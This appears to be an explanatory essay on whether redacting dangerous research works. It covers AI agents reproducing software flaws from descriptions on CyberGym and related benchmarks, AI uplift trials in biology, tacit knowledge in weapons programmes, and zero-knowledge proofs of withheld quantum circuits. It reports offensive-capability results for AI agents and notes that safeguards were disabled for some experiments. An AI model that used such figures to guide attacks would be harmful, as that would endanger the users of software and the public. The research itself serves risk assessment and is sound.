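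### Screening papers one at a time

To filter training data or redact papers, someone first has to find the dangerous passages. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much dual-use material biologists put in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They collected 52,713 preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A keyword search reduced these to 2,361, and GPT-4.1 scored the 1,000 most recent, three times each, on 17 criteria. It flagged 232 on at least one criterion.

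That is 23% of the papers it scored but a much smaller share of the whole collection. If the same rate applied to the other papers that matched a keyword, the total would be about 550, or 1% of all the preprints. This is a rough guess, because the 1,000 papers were not a random sample.

The team searched only English-language preprints on one server and used only their titles and abstracts, so it could not tell what the methods sections contained. It took its lists of dangerous agents from the United States and the Australia Group, an international export-control forum. The study had no large-scale check by human experts, and the team warns that its scores measure what information is available, not whether anyone could use it.

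The scores were also unreliable. On nine of the 17 criteria, GPT-4.1's three runs agreed too little to meet even the usual standard for exploratory work. A second model gave the same 1,000 papers an average score about a sixth as high. The number of papers such a screen flags may therefore depend more on the model than on the papers.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that journals could keep abstracts open and restrict detailed methods to authenticated researchers. But if an abstract alone is enough for a model to flag a paper, as in their own results, the information that led to the flag would remain public. The team also released its annotated data, although a list of the papers that look most dangerous is itself a compilation and may save a reader some searching. The Energy Department was much more cautious with the Nth Country bibliography, but the physicists had chosen those sources with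 far more expertise than a keyword search and a model's reading of abstracts can offer.

Scoring papers separately cannot detect danger that arises only when papers are combined. Two harmless abstracts would each pass, even if together they revealed what a third paper had left out. The 52,713 preprints form nearly 1.4 billion pairs, too many for human reviewers to compare. Journals could use a model to look for dangerous combinations before publishing a redacted paper, but it would also have to search all other public information and repeat the search as new papers appeared.

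## How much a short description of a software flaw gives an attacker

People who try to fill the gaps in a redacted paper seldom record how far they got. Software flaws are easier to study because a researcher can describe the same flaw to different attackers in more or less detail, then run the program to see which attackers succeed. Testing an old flaw that the software's maker has fixed harms nobody. AI agents, language models that run commands and react to the results, can act as the attackers, so one team can repeat the comparison on hundreds of flaws.

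Most of these tests count an attempt as successful if the agent produces an input that triggers the flaw, usually crashing the program. An exploit has to use the flaw to steal data or take control. Agents do this far less often, so crash rates overstate what a real attacker could do.

### Early measurements

Attackers can use a security update to find and exploit a flaw, even if the published description leaves out the details. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) compared five Microsoft programs before and after security updates. Their software used the differences to produce attack inputs automatically, usually within minutes, and needed no description of the flaws. Some of the inputs could only crash a program. Because updates reached users at different times, anyone who got one early could attack people who were still waiting.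 Brumley and colleagues suggested sending everyone the encrypted update first, then releasing the key to all of them at once.

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a flaw's entry in a public catalogue helps an AI agent exploit it. They had an agent built on GPT-4 attack 15 publicly known flaws. When given the entries, it exploited 13 of the flaws (87%). Without them, it correctly identified the flaw in about a third of cases but exploited only one (7%). The eight open-source models they tested exploited none.

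The difference of 80 percentage points probably overstates how much useful information the descriptions themselves contained. The agent could search the web, and the security researcher Chris Rohlf pointed out that working exploits for many of these flaws were already posted there. The descriptions may have helped partly by telling the agent what to search for. Fifteen flaws is also a small sample. Fang and colleagues themselves disclosed only part of their method, leaving the agent's instructions out of the paper at OpenAI's request.

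### CyberGym's four levels of information

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built a much larger test from 1,507 old flaws in 188 software projects. To succeed, an agent must produce an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. The test has four levels, each of which adds information:

- Level 0 gives only the program's source code.
- Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words.
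- Level 2 adds crash data that show where in the code the program failed.
- Level 3 adds the fix and the repaired code.

A researcher who finds a flaw has similar choices, from saying nothing to publishing a summary, a fuller report or the fix.

Wang and colleagues compared the levels using GPT-4.1, which reproduced 3.5% of the flaws from the code alone (Level 0) and 9.4% when it also had a description of a couple of dozen words. The description almost tripled the agent's success rate, but it still failed on about nine flaws in ten. The crash data and the fix raised success well above 9.4%. GPT-4.1 could have read about some of the flaws during its training, but this does not seem to explain its success at Level 0, because it also reproduced 3.5% (5 of 142) of the flaws that became public after its training data ended.

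These descriptions were more informative than a cautious warning would be. Wang and colleagues based them on developers' notes about the fixes, and dropped cases where the notes had too little detail about the flaw's location or cause. A cautious warning would presumably have helped GPT-4.1 less.

How much a warning helps an attacker probably depends on what it omits. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 110 flaws in 15 web applications. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models, found and exploited 16.1% of the flaws when given only the application's address. Most agents improved substantially when they were also told which pages contained flaws, and one gained 21.8 percentage points. Adding the type of flaw helped less, and less consistently. With both hints, GPT-5.5 reached 33.0%.

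In a second set of tasks, agents had to spread from one computer through an organisation's internal network. A map of the network barely helped several of them, because they still had to work out which machines were weak. Hints about specific weaknesses helped more, and raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%. In both sets of tasks, the most useful hints saved the agent a long search. This fits Lewis and colleagues' view that the most hazardous piece of a puzzle is the one that is hardest to find. For web flaws at least, a warning that describes the kind of flaw but not its location should help an attacker less than one that gives the location but not the kind.

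### Scores in late 2026

In the original CyberGym paper, GPT-5 had the best result, scoring 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks when given descriptions of the flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model scored 83.1%, and several companies now claim more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst.

Much smaller models can now use a description too. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve versions of freely downloadable models on a single graphics card, using ten CyberGym tasks with descriptions. Every version, including one with only 4 billion parameters, solved most of the six easier tasks. In almost every run the paper examined, even the failed ones, the description was enough for the model to name the right part of the code and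 have the right idea about what was wrong. In the failed runs, the model lacked the skill to turn that idea into a working input.

Further training can supply some of that skill. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that training on cybersecurity tasks raised the CyberGym score of a downloadable 27-billion-parameter model from 54.5% to 63.2%.

The CyberGym scores are less exact than they look because some tasks have inconsistent materials. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 tasks and found this problem in 338 (22.4%). In 205 tasks, the supposedly repaired program still contained a flaw that matched the description. In another 110, the description and the fix both concerned a different flaw from the one in the crash report.

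Ding and Wu also examined a complete run by GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, which had passed 1,286 tasks (85.3%). They judged that 89 of the passing inputs had triggered a flaw other than the intended one, and found too little evidence to judge another 10. Without those 99, the score falls to 78.8%. A language model made many of these judgements, which Ding and Wu say still need independent checking.

The lower figure better measures how much a description helps, because an agent that finds a different flaw may not have needed the description. But the other flaw may be just as useful to an attacker.

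### Whether descriptions matter less to stronger models

If a model can find a flaw unaided, withholding the description should achieve little. The gap between CyberGym's levels should therefore narrow as models improve. Nobody appears to have measured this by running a leading model from late 2026 on the full test at all four levels. Companies mostly publish results for Level 1 alone, as depthfirst complains.

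Several smaller or different tests provide partial evidence. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the newest, gave agents only the finished programs from before and after the fix, without the source code. The researchers switched off the models' safeguards for the main experiments. The table shows what difference extra information made in each test.

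| Test | Model | With less information | With more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 15 flaws | GPT-4 | 7% (no description) | 87% (description) |
| Wang and colleagues, 1,507 flaws | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% (code alone) | 9.4% (code and description) |
| *BountyBench*, 40 flaws | o3 | 12.5% (no information) | 47.5% (details of a specific flaw) |
| Liu and colleagues, 110 web flaws | GPT-5.5 | 16.1% (address only) | 33.0% (location and type) |
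| Wijayadi and colleagues, 50 flaws | Kimi K3 | 64% (both programs) | 70% (both programs and description) |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, 50 flaws | GPT-5.6 | 90% (both programs) | 86% (both programs and description) |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty and in what counts as success. In *BountyBench*, for example, the extra details included a check for the exact attack the agent had to carry out, which is far more than a warning would contain.

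The last two rows are the most relevant to a company that has already released a fix. With the description, Kimi K3, the weaker model, succeeded on three more of the 50 flaws. GPT-5.6 succeeded on two fewer, which is probably chance. The description added nothing useful that GPT-5.6 could not work out by comparing the old program with the new one.

The fix itself revealed much more. Wijayadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on 20 of the flaws with and without the repaired program. It triggered 11 flaws and produced two working exploits when it had only the old program, compared with 18 and five when it had both. The team also reviewed all 26 successful exploits by the three models in its main experiment and found that the changes in the fix had led the agent to the flaw it used in 17 of them.

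If GPT-5.6 can find 55% of flaws without hints, as it did with 11 of those 20, even a perfect description could add at most 45 percentage points. GPT-4.1 found 3.5% without hints, so a description could have added up to 96.5 points, but it added only about six because the model was too weak to benefit more.

Models of middling ability may have gained the most from descriptions. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) gave agents 920 flawed programs without descriptions of the flaws and asked them to find a flaw and fix it. Models from early 2026 found and fixed the intended flaw in 15.7% to 26.2% of cases. At about that time, Mythos scored 83.1% with descriptions. Descriptions account for only part of this gap, because Mythos was a stronger model than those that Shi and colleagues tested, and fixing a flaw is extra work. That part was still probably much larger than the six-point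 gap for GPT-4.1. Descriptions seem to help weak attackers a little, middling ones a lot and the strongest less than the middling ones, as Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" predicts.

Tests that count only the intended flaw overstate how much a description helps an attacker who just wants a way in. In Shi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 found and fixed the intended flaw in only 22.2% of the programs, but it crashed 67.9% of them in some way. When a description is withheld, a capable agent with the source code can often find a different flaw.

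### Vague warnings in practice

People can also rebuild incomplete reports, though more slowly. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025), eight security experts tried to reproduce 150 flaws from public reports that included demonstrations. Such reports typically lacked about 30% of the information a reader needs, often by oversight. The experts reproduced 28% of the flaws directly, and 78.7% when they combined reports from different sources and used a language model to infer missing parts and diagnose errors. The result shows how much a patient reader can recover from scattered sources, although these gaps were not designed to stop anyone.

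The best-known attempt to keep a warning vague involved a flaw in the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky found in early 2008 that attackers could send people who typed a correct website name to a fake site. He told the main software makers, and sixteen experts met at Microsoft on 31 March to plan a joint fix. The flaw stayed secret for more than three months.

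On 8 July the companies released their fixes together. Kaminsky announced that the flaw was serious, but withheld the details and asked other researchers not to speculate in public until his talk on 6 August. The fix was a general precaution that some experts had recommended for years, so comparing the old and new software did not immediately reveal the flaw.

The details stayed secret for 13 of the 29 days Kaminsky wanted. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a German security researcher, published a guess at how the flaw worked. It was largely right, although he wrote that he had done almost no work on network protocols. The security firm Matasano, which already knew the details, then posted a full explanation. It soon withdrew the post and apologised, but others had already copied it. Working attack code was public two days later.

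By the end of July, attackers had used the flaw against an AT&T server in Texas and sent some people who were trying to reach Google to a fake page. There were few reports of other damage. Kaminsky ran a website where people could test whether they were at risk. In the first days after the announcement, 86% of the tests found the flaw, and by about 24 July that had fallen to 52%. The 13 days gave many network operators time to install the fix, although the site's visitors were not a random sample.

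Dullien knew from the announcement that a particular system had a serious flaw and that looking for it was worth an expert's time. That was enough for a capable outsider to guess the flaw. Without Matasano's post, his guess might have remained one of several. The post confirmed it, much as the government had vouched for Morland's article through its statements in court.

In October 2026, word of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, leaked before PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes widespread fear that attackers using AI would move faster than the repairs. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily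 limited access to their own sites.

By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed* (2026) reported no mass attacks by then, so the known harm in those first days was mostly disruption from website owners' own precautions. It is hard to say how much the leak helped the attackers, because anyone could study the fixes in PHP's public source code from 21 October. Working attacks appeared within five days of the PHP fixes, whereas attack code in Kaminsky's case appeared 15 days after the fix.

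### What carries over to biology and AI

Software is arguably a special case, because attackers can test their guesses with little effort and software makers can release patches. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against treating software as a model for AI.

These success rates are a poor guide to biology because software is so quick to test. An agent can try hundreds of inputs in an afternoon and see whether each one crashes the program. The attacker also has the whole program, so the missing information is always available, unlike the withheld botulinum sequence. Redaction probably protects less in software than in almost any other field.

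Even for software, the tests may make reconstruction look easier than it is. *ReproBench* (2026) points out that existing tests give the agent a program that is already built or running. An attacker may first have to recreate the right version and settings, and trouble with this step was one of the main reasons the experts in Dang and colleagues' study failed.

Patches limit how long a flaw is useful to an attacker, though they don't change how much a description helps the attacker find it. They also work more slowly than people often assume. Wijayadi and colleagues recount that 3% of the secure sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable to Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, almost two months after its disclosure. Where no patch exists, as with many biological threats and some weaknesses in cryptography, a two-week delay helps defenders much less,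 because they may have nothing to install during it.

In AI capability research, as in software, researchers can often test an idea cheaply, as the Berkeley team did when it tried DeepSeek's method on a small model, so they may soon work out a detail that a paper leaves out. But as in laboratory biology, there is no patch, because no update can remove a capability from models that people have already downloaded. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect redaction to work better in laboratory biology than the software results suggest, but not in AI research, except where rivals lack the computing power to test their guesses.

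## Practical skill that written accounts leave out

An attacker who works out a withheld software flaw needs little more than a computer to use it, but one who works out a withheld laboratory method still has to carry it out, often with unfamiliar equipment and nobody to ask. Several scholars argue that most attackers would fail at this stage because they lack tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and from one another. If so, a dangerous paper gives attackers little help, whether or not its methods are cut.

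How far this holds depends on whether the skill can be written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who applied the idea to nuclear weapons in 1995: "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Publications can't reveal skill that is impossible to put into words, but skill that simply hasn't been written down yet may appear in a later paper or in a conversation with an AI model.

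### A laser that nobody built from papers

The classic evidence concerns a harmless device, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built one before could make the simpler version in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how seven British laboratories tried to build their own. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned to build working lasers by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had the technique, or by taking on people from it.

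In *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins later told Physics Today that the laser worked only if a certain electrical lead was short, a detail the papers left out. People who had visited a working laboratory copied its metal frame, which held a heavy component close to the laser. People with only a circuit diagram naturally put the component on the bench, which made the lead too long, and their lasers didn't work.

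Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. Another laboratory found such precision impossible. An American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes, with complete success.

Nobody had written down either lesson, but somebody could have, since each fits in a sentence. After studying a Russian measurement on sapphire that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat, Collins himself suggested that a small addition to experimental reports could make findings easier to reproduce.

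Scientists also left some details out of the laser papers on purpose. Collins found that the early articles were mainly claims to have been first. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", because then they would know as much as you do. The early failures are therefore partly evidence that withholding details works. Later papers were much more detailed. In 1974, an American laboratory trying to follow an article that listed even the manufacturers' part numbers began by telephoning the authors. The website Commoncog quotes a later summary in which Collins says that scientists who relied only on such detailed papers also failed.

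### Copying the atomic bomb

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their 1995 paper, MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the world could partly uninvent nuclear weapons, because much of the skill needed to build them would die with the people who have it. As evidence, they cite past groups that had excellent written information but still had to redo most of the work.

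The wartime physicists expected the atomic bomb to be easy to design. Robert Oppenheimer thought in 1942 that about six people could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 43 staff. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Most of the unexpected work was engineering.

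In 1945 Soviet designers received a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs and decided to copy it. They took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said his team had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Officials questioned why he needed the 70 people he asked for, and he eventually needed many times that number.

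Britain had documents and more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some of whom helped write a manual from memory. The British copy of the bomb still took five years, and the team changed the design along the way because of safety worries.

It is hard to say how much of these delays was due to missing skill, because the Soviet Union also had to create a whole atomic industry in a country devastated by war, and British organisations with other priorities were slow to release skilled staff. The stolen description was also an important help because, together with the Smyth Report, it gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

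A second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's written knowledge, and its first three tests failed or fell far short. MacKenzie acknowledges that this was partly because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. He also reports that the first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which counts against his argument. Those countries had to rebuild the skill, and they did so mostly without much personal contact with anyone who already had it.

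Dennis's 2013 article in a CIA journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, draws a more modest conclusion that fits this record better. Dennis thinks a country without the skill will probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but is unlikely to have to give up. China reportedly gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982, and Dennis thinks the blueprints did little to speed up the Pakistani programme. The Nth Country Experiment supports the same view, since its physicists' paper design was a small part of the work of building a bomb.

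None of this is very reassuring about attackers with modest aims. MacKenzie and Spinardi say their research does not rule out that someone who had the material could make a crude nuclear device fairly quickly by taking short cuts.

### Biological weapons programmes

Skill should matter more in work with living organisms, because they change over time and react to how people handle them. The physician Adalja (2015) notes in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* that Kathleen Vogel applied the idea of tacit knowledge to biological weapons. The fullest account is by the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan.

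Her 2014 book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, describes programmes with plenty of money and documents but disappointing results. The Soviet programme lasted sixty years and cost an estimated $35 billion, but its work on engineered pathogens apparently never got past the exploratory phase. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent six years and about $10 million on biological weapons and failed at every stage. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that published documents are not enough for anyone to repeat such work, and she opposes restrictions on publishing them.

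She puts much of the blame on how programmes are organised. Specialists in different stages of the work have to learn from one another, but secret programmes keep them apart. In several programmes, including Aum's, leaders punished failure, so staff reported false results. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that small programmes face the same constraints as large ones, and that covert programmes suffer most because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge.

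This is good evidence that documents and money don't guarantee a weapon, but weaker evidence that documents don't matter, since bad management could have ruined these programmes whatever their staff had read. The Soviet programme fell short of its ambitions, but its scientists did turn several known pathogens into weapons. A well-run group with a simpler goal might not meet the same obstacles.

### Putting the skill into words or machines

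Skill can also become easier to acquire. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the technique into a machine, and users now only need to learn to run the machine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, describes biological workflows as increasingly automated.

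Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that machines rarely automate a whole task, so somebody still has to adapt them to a new laboratory and notice when they go wrong. That was a strong answer in 2014, but people now ask AI models to help them notice and correct errors.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, that safety assessments have wrongly assumed that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people cannot easily put into words. They say that people can describe much of what success requires, and that AI models can already pass some of it on. They cite the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb, and discuss past efforts to document the steps of producing viruses.

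The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without an apprenticeship. But chemicals behave more predictably than living organisms, and one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed. A beginner also may not be able to follow even a good written procedure. Brent and McKelvey have a stronger case when they say that nobody should assume the skill is out of reach. Researchers can test whether AI models can convey it.

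### Trials of AI help

Written tests suggest that models contain a great deal of knowledge about laboratory work. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation organisation METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that models also help beginners answer such questions, except on a set of long-form virology tasks, where novices without AI did slightly better (0.582 against 0.534).

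Findings on whether models help people plan an attack have changed as models have improved. RAND (2024) found that early models mostly repeated what was already on the internet and did not substantially increase the risk. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The model raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

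Anthropic has since reported larger effects for experts. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial reported with Claude Mythos Preview, the scores were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, but even the best plans were not fully workable. Both were the company's own tests of written work, and they didn't measure what the experts could do in a laboratory.

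Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial at the research organisation Active Site in mid-2025, and found that AI made no clear difference to how many novices completed the core sequence of tasks. The novices received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers arranged for the models to run without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

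In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% in the group with only the internet. The difference just missed statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded without one.

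Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This complicates both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge, because a video can show a technique that its maker would struggle to describe. Some skill can therefore spread widely without anyone putting it into words or teaching it in person.

AI was least useful on a task that involved assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Novices with AI requested their first materials sooner than novices without it, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Much of the difficulty in this task came from getting specific facts right rather than from manual skill.

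For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the control group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

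The trial may overstate what novices could do in reality, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. It may also understate what they could do, because 40% of those with AI never showed the models a photograph of their work, and the models are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with newer models, or one with trained biologists, who could make better use of the help.

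A large gain in laboratory skill might not raise the risk proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because they thought most people who gained the skill would still lack something else, such as motive or materials.

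### When cutting text makes a difference

In an invented example, an attacker needs both the right method and the skill to carry it out. A novice gets the right method 90% of the time after reading the full paper, but only 50% of the time after reading a redacted one.

| | Chance of having the skill | Success with full paper | Success with redacted paper | Percentage points prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
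| No AI help | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.4 |
| AI supplies much of the skill | 20% | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| AI also supplies most of the missing details | 20% | 18% | 17% | 1 |

When few people have the practical skill, the redaction prevents little harm because most novices would fail even with the full paper. If AI makes the skill common, the same redaction prevents twenty times as much harm. But most of that benefit disappears if the AI can also work out what the editors cut. In this example, that ability raises the chance of getting the right method from the redacted paper to 85%.

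The models in Hong and colleagues' trial were closest to the second row, though they conveyed far less skill than that row assumes. They helped novices with a common procedure but made mistakes about specific sequences and materials, the sort of details an editor would remove. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer of these mistakes. Removing such details will therefore probably protect less as these systems spread.

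Skill and knowledge usually go together in people, although the example treats them as independent. A French and a British laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building one version of the laser, and groups that capable have little need for a rival's paper. Redaction most hinders people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", such as trained biologists from a neighbouring field. The tacit-knowledge argument is weakest for them because they already have much of the skill.

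If skill passes mainly between people, then visits, telephone calls and job offers deserve at least as much attention as a paper's text. The laboratory that telephoned the laser's designers got answers that were not in the article. Researchers who redact a paper can likewise give the missing details to colleagues they know, and an attacker would have more trouble getting them to talk.

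## Proving a result without publishing the method

Colleagues who receive the missing details in private can check a redacted claim, but everyone else has to trust the authors. The authors may be wrong, as Arnon's team was about the antitoxins. Defenders may also ignore a true warning because they cannot confirm it.

One old solution is to use the method without explaining it. Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, recalls that sixteenth-century mathematicians proved they could solve difficult equations by challenging their rivals to contests. That doesn't help a researcher whose method nobody can run yet, or who would have to harm someone to demonstrate it. Cryptography offers two alternatives. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A published fingerprint lets authors show later what they had on a particular date.

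### How the two tools work

A fingerprint, which cryptographers call a hash, is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file of any length. In practice nobody can work out the file from its fingerprint, or find a second file with the same one. An author who wants to keep a report secret can therefore publish its fingerprint now and the report later. Readers can then run the program on the report, and if the fingerprints match, the author had exactly that text when the first one was published.

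Scientists used a rough version of this centuries ago. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that Robert Hooke first published his law of springs as a scrambled Latin phrase and unscrambled it two years later.

A fingerprint shows very little until the author releases the report, because the file behind it could contain anything. It also hides a text only if nobody can guess it. If the secret is "yes" or "no", an outsider can compute the fingerprints of both words and see which one matches.

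A zero-knowledge proof lets readers check a claim immediately. The kind discussed here takes three steps:

1. The author publishes a program that checks whether a secret file has the claimed property.
2. The author runs the program on the file, using software that converts the record of the run into a short mathematical proof that every step followed the program.
3. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the file.

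Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* illustrates this with a program that adds two secret numbers. A proof that the program produced 5 convinces readers that the author put in two numbers that add up to 5, without revealing whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. But readers also have to trust that the program really adds, and that assumption turned out to matter a great deal.

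### Google's secret circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, software updates and most cryptocurrencies. A large enough quantum computer could break it with a method that has been public since 1994. No such computer exists, so defenders rely on estimates of how large it would have to be. The estimates count logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of memory, and Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long an attack takes. Researchers lower these estimates by designing better circuits, the lists of operations the computer would carry out.

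*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), published on 30 March 2026 by a team led by Google Quantum AI, gave much lower estimates of the resources needed for breaking elliptic curve keys. One of the team's designs needed at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another needed at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Among earlier designs, the most compact needed only 1,100 qubits but over 100 billion gates, while the best for speed needed about 200 million gates but more than twice as many qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could run their attack, nearly 20 times fewer than before. If the machine had done the first half of the work in advance, it could break a key in about nine minutes, which is roughly how long a Bitcoin payment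 waits for confirmation.

Google's researchers had published their earlier attack designs in full. This time they withheld the circuits because they thought the risk of misuse had grown. They still wanted the estimates to be public, since people who overestimate the resources an attack requires may put off replacing vulnerable systems. Those systems are hard to replace, and the team argued that security researchers often delay publishing flaws that take a long time to fix. The team also worried that an unsupported estimate could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, whose value depends partly on trust. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said Google had discussed the release with the US government, and they urged other research teams to follow its example.

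Gidney (2026), who co-wrote the paper, said in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he had found the more efficient method a year earlier and intended to publish it, but met resistance. Publishing a proof instead was a compromise, and he was easy to persuade, partly because he had always wanted to publish one.

The proof showed only that the team had two circuits for one step, which the attack repeats 28 times. One circuit used at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates, and the other at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. The proof did not cover the headline figures for the whole attack, which follow from a formula in the paper. Each repetition needs about 200,000 extra gates, so an attack using the first circuit needs 28 × 2.9 million, or about 81 million gates, within the stated limit of 90 million.

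The checking program tried each circuit on 9,024 inputs and found no wrong answers. It generated the inputs from the circuit itself, so the team could not choose easy ones. If a circuit failed on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99 to the power of 9,024, or about one in 10³⁹. The attack can tolerate a few errors, so the team did not need to prove that the circuits were perfect.

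Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptography, points out in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* that Google's proof did not cover the rest of the attack, or the assumption that engineers can build half a million sufficiently reliable qubits. Google's paper also did not state how small errors add up over 28 repetitions. Symbolic Software complained that readers could verify the claim Google had chosen but could not check the design for mistakes or improve it. It feared that less trustworthy groups would adopt the same practice.

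Even so, the firm immediately advised all its clients to design new systems to withstand quantum computers. It reasoned that wasting some money by preparing too early was better than exposing secrets permanently by preparing too late. So the warning worked on at least one sceptical reader who had not seen the circuits. The proof may have contributed little, since the firm already considered Google's team very credible.

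### A forged proof

About two weeks after Google's paper, Trail of Bits published a false proof that passed Google's verification. The firm claimed a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, apparently beating both of Google's circuits. The circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates and broke a basic rule of quantum computing. Specialists would have been suspicious of a count of zero, but the firm could have made the proof show a believable number instead.

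The cryptography behind the proof was sound, but Google's checking program miscounted the gates and accepted operations that no quantum computer could perform. Google corrected the program, and Babbush and colleagues noted the fix in a version of the paper dated 15 April. Their circuits had not changed, and Trail of Bits said the scientific claims were unaffected.

Before the fix, a swindler hoping to frighten cryptocurrency investors could have forged a proof of a breakthrough that never happened. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs still require people to trust someone, but they have to rely on programmers, compilers and cryptographers instead of experts in the subject.

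The firm found the errors only because Google had published the checking program with clear instructions. Researchers who withhold a method should therefore publish everything about how they checked it, and preferably ask outsiders to attack the checking program before announcing the result.

### The circuits rebuilt

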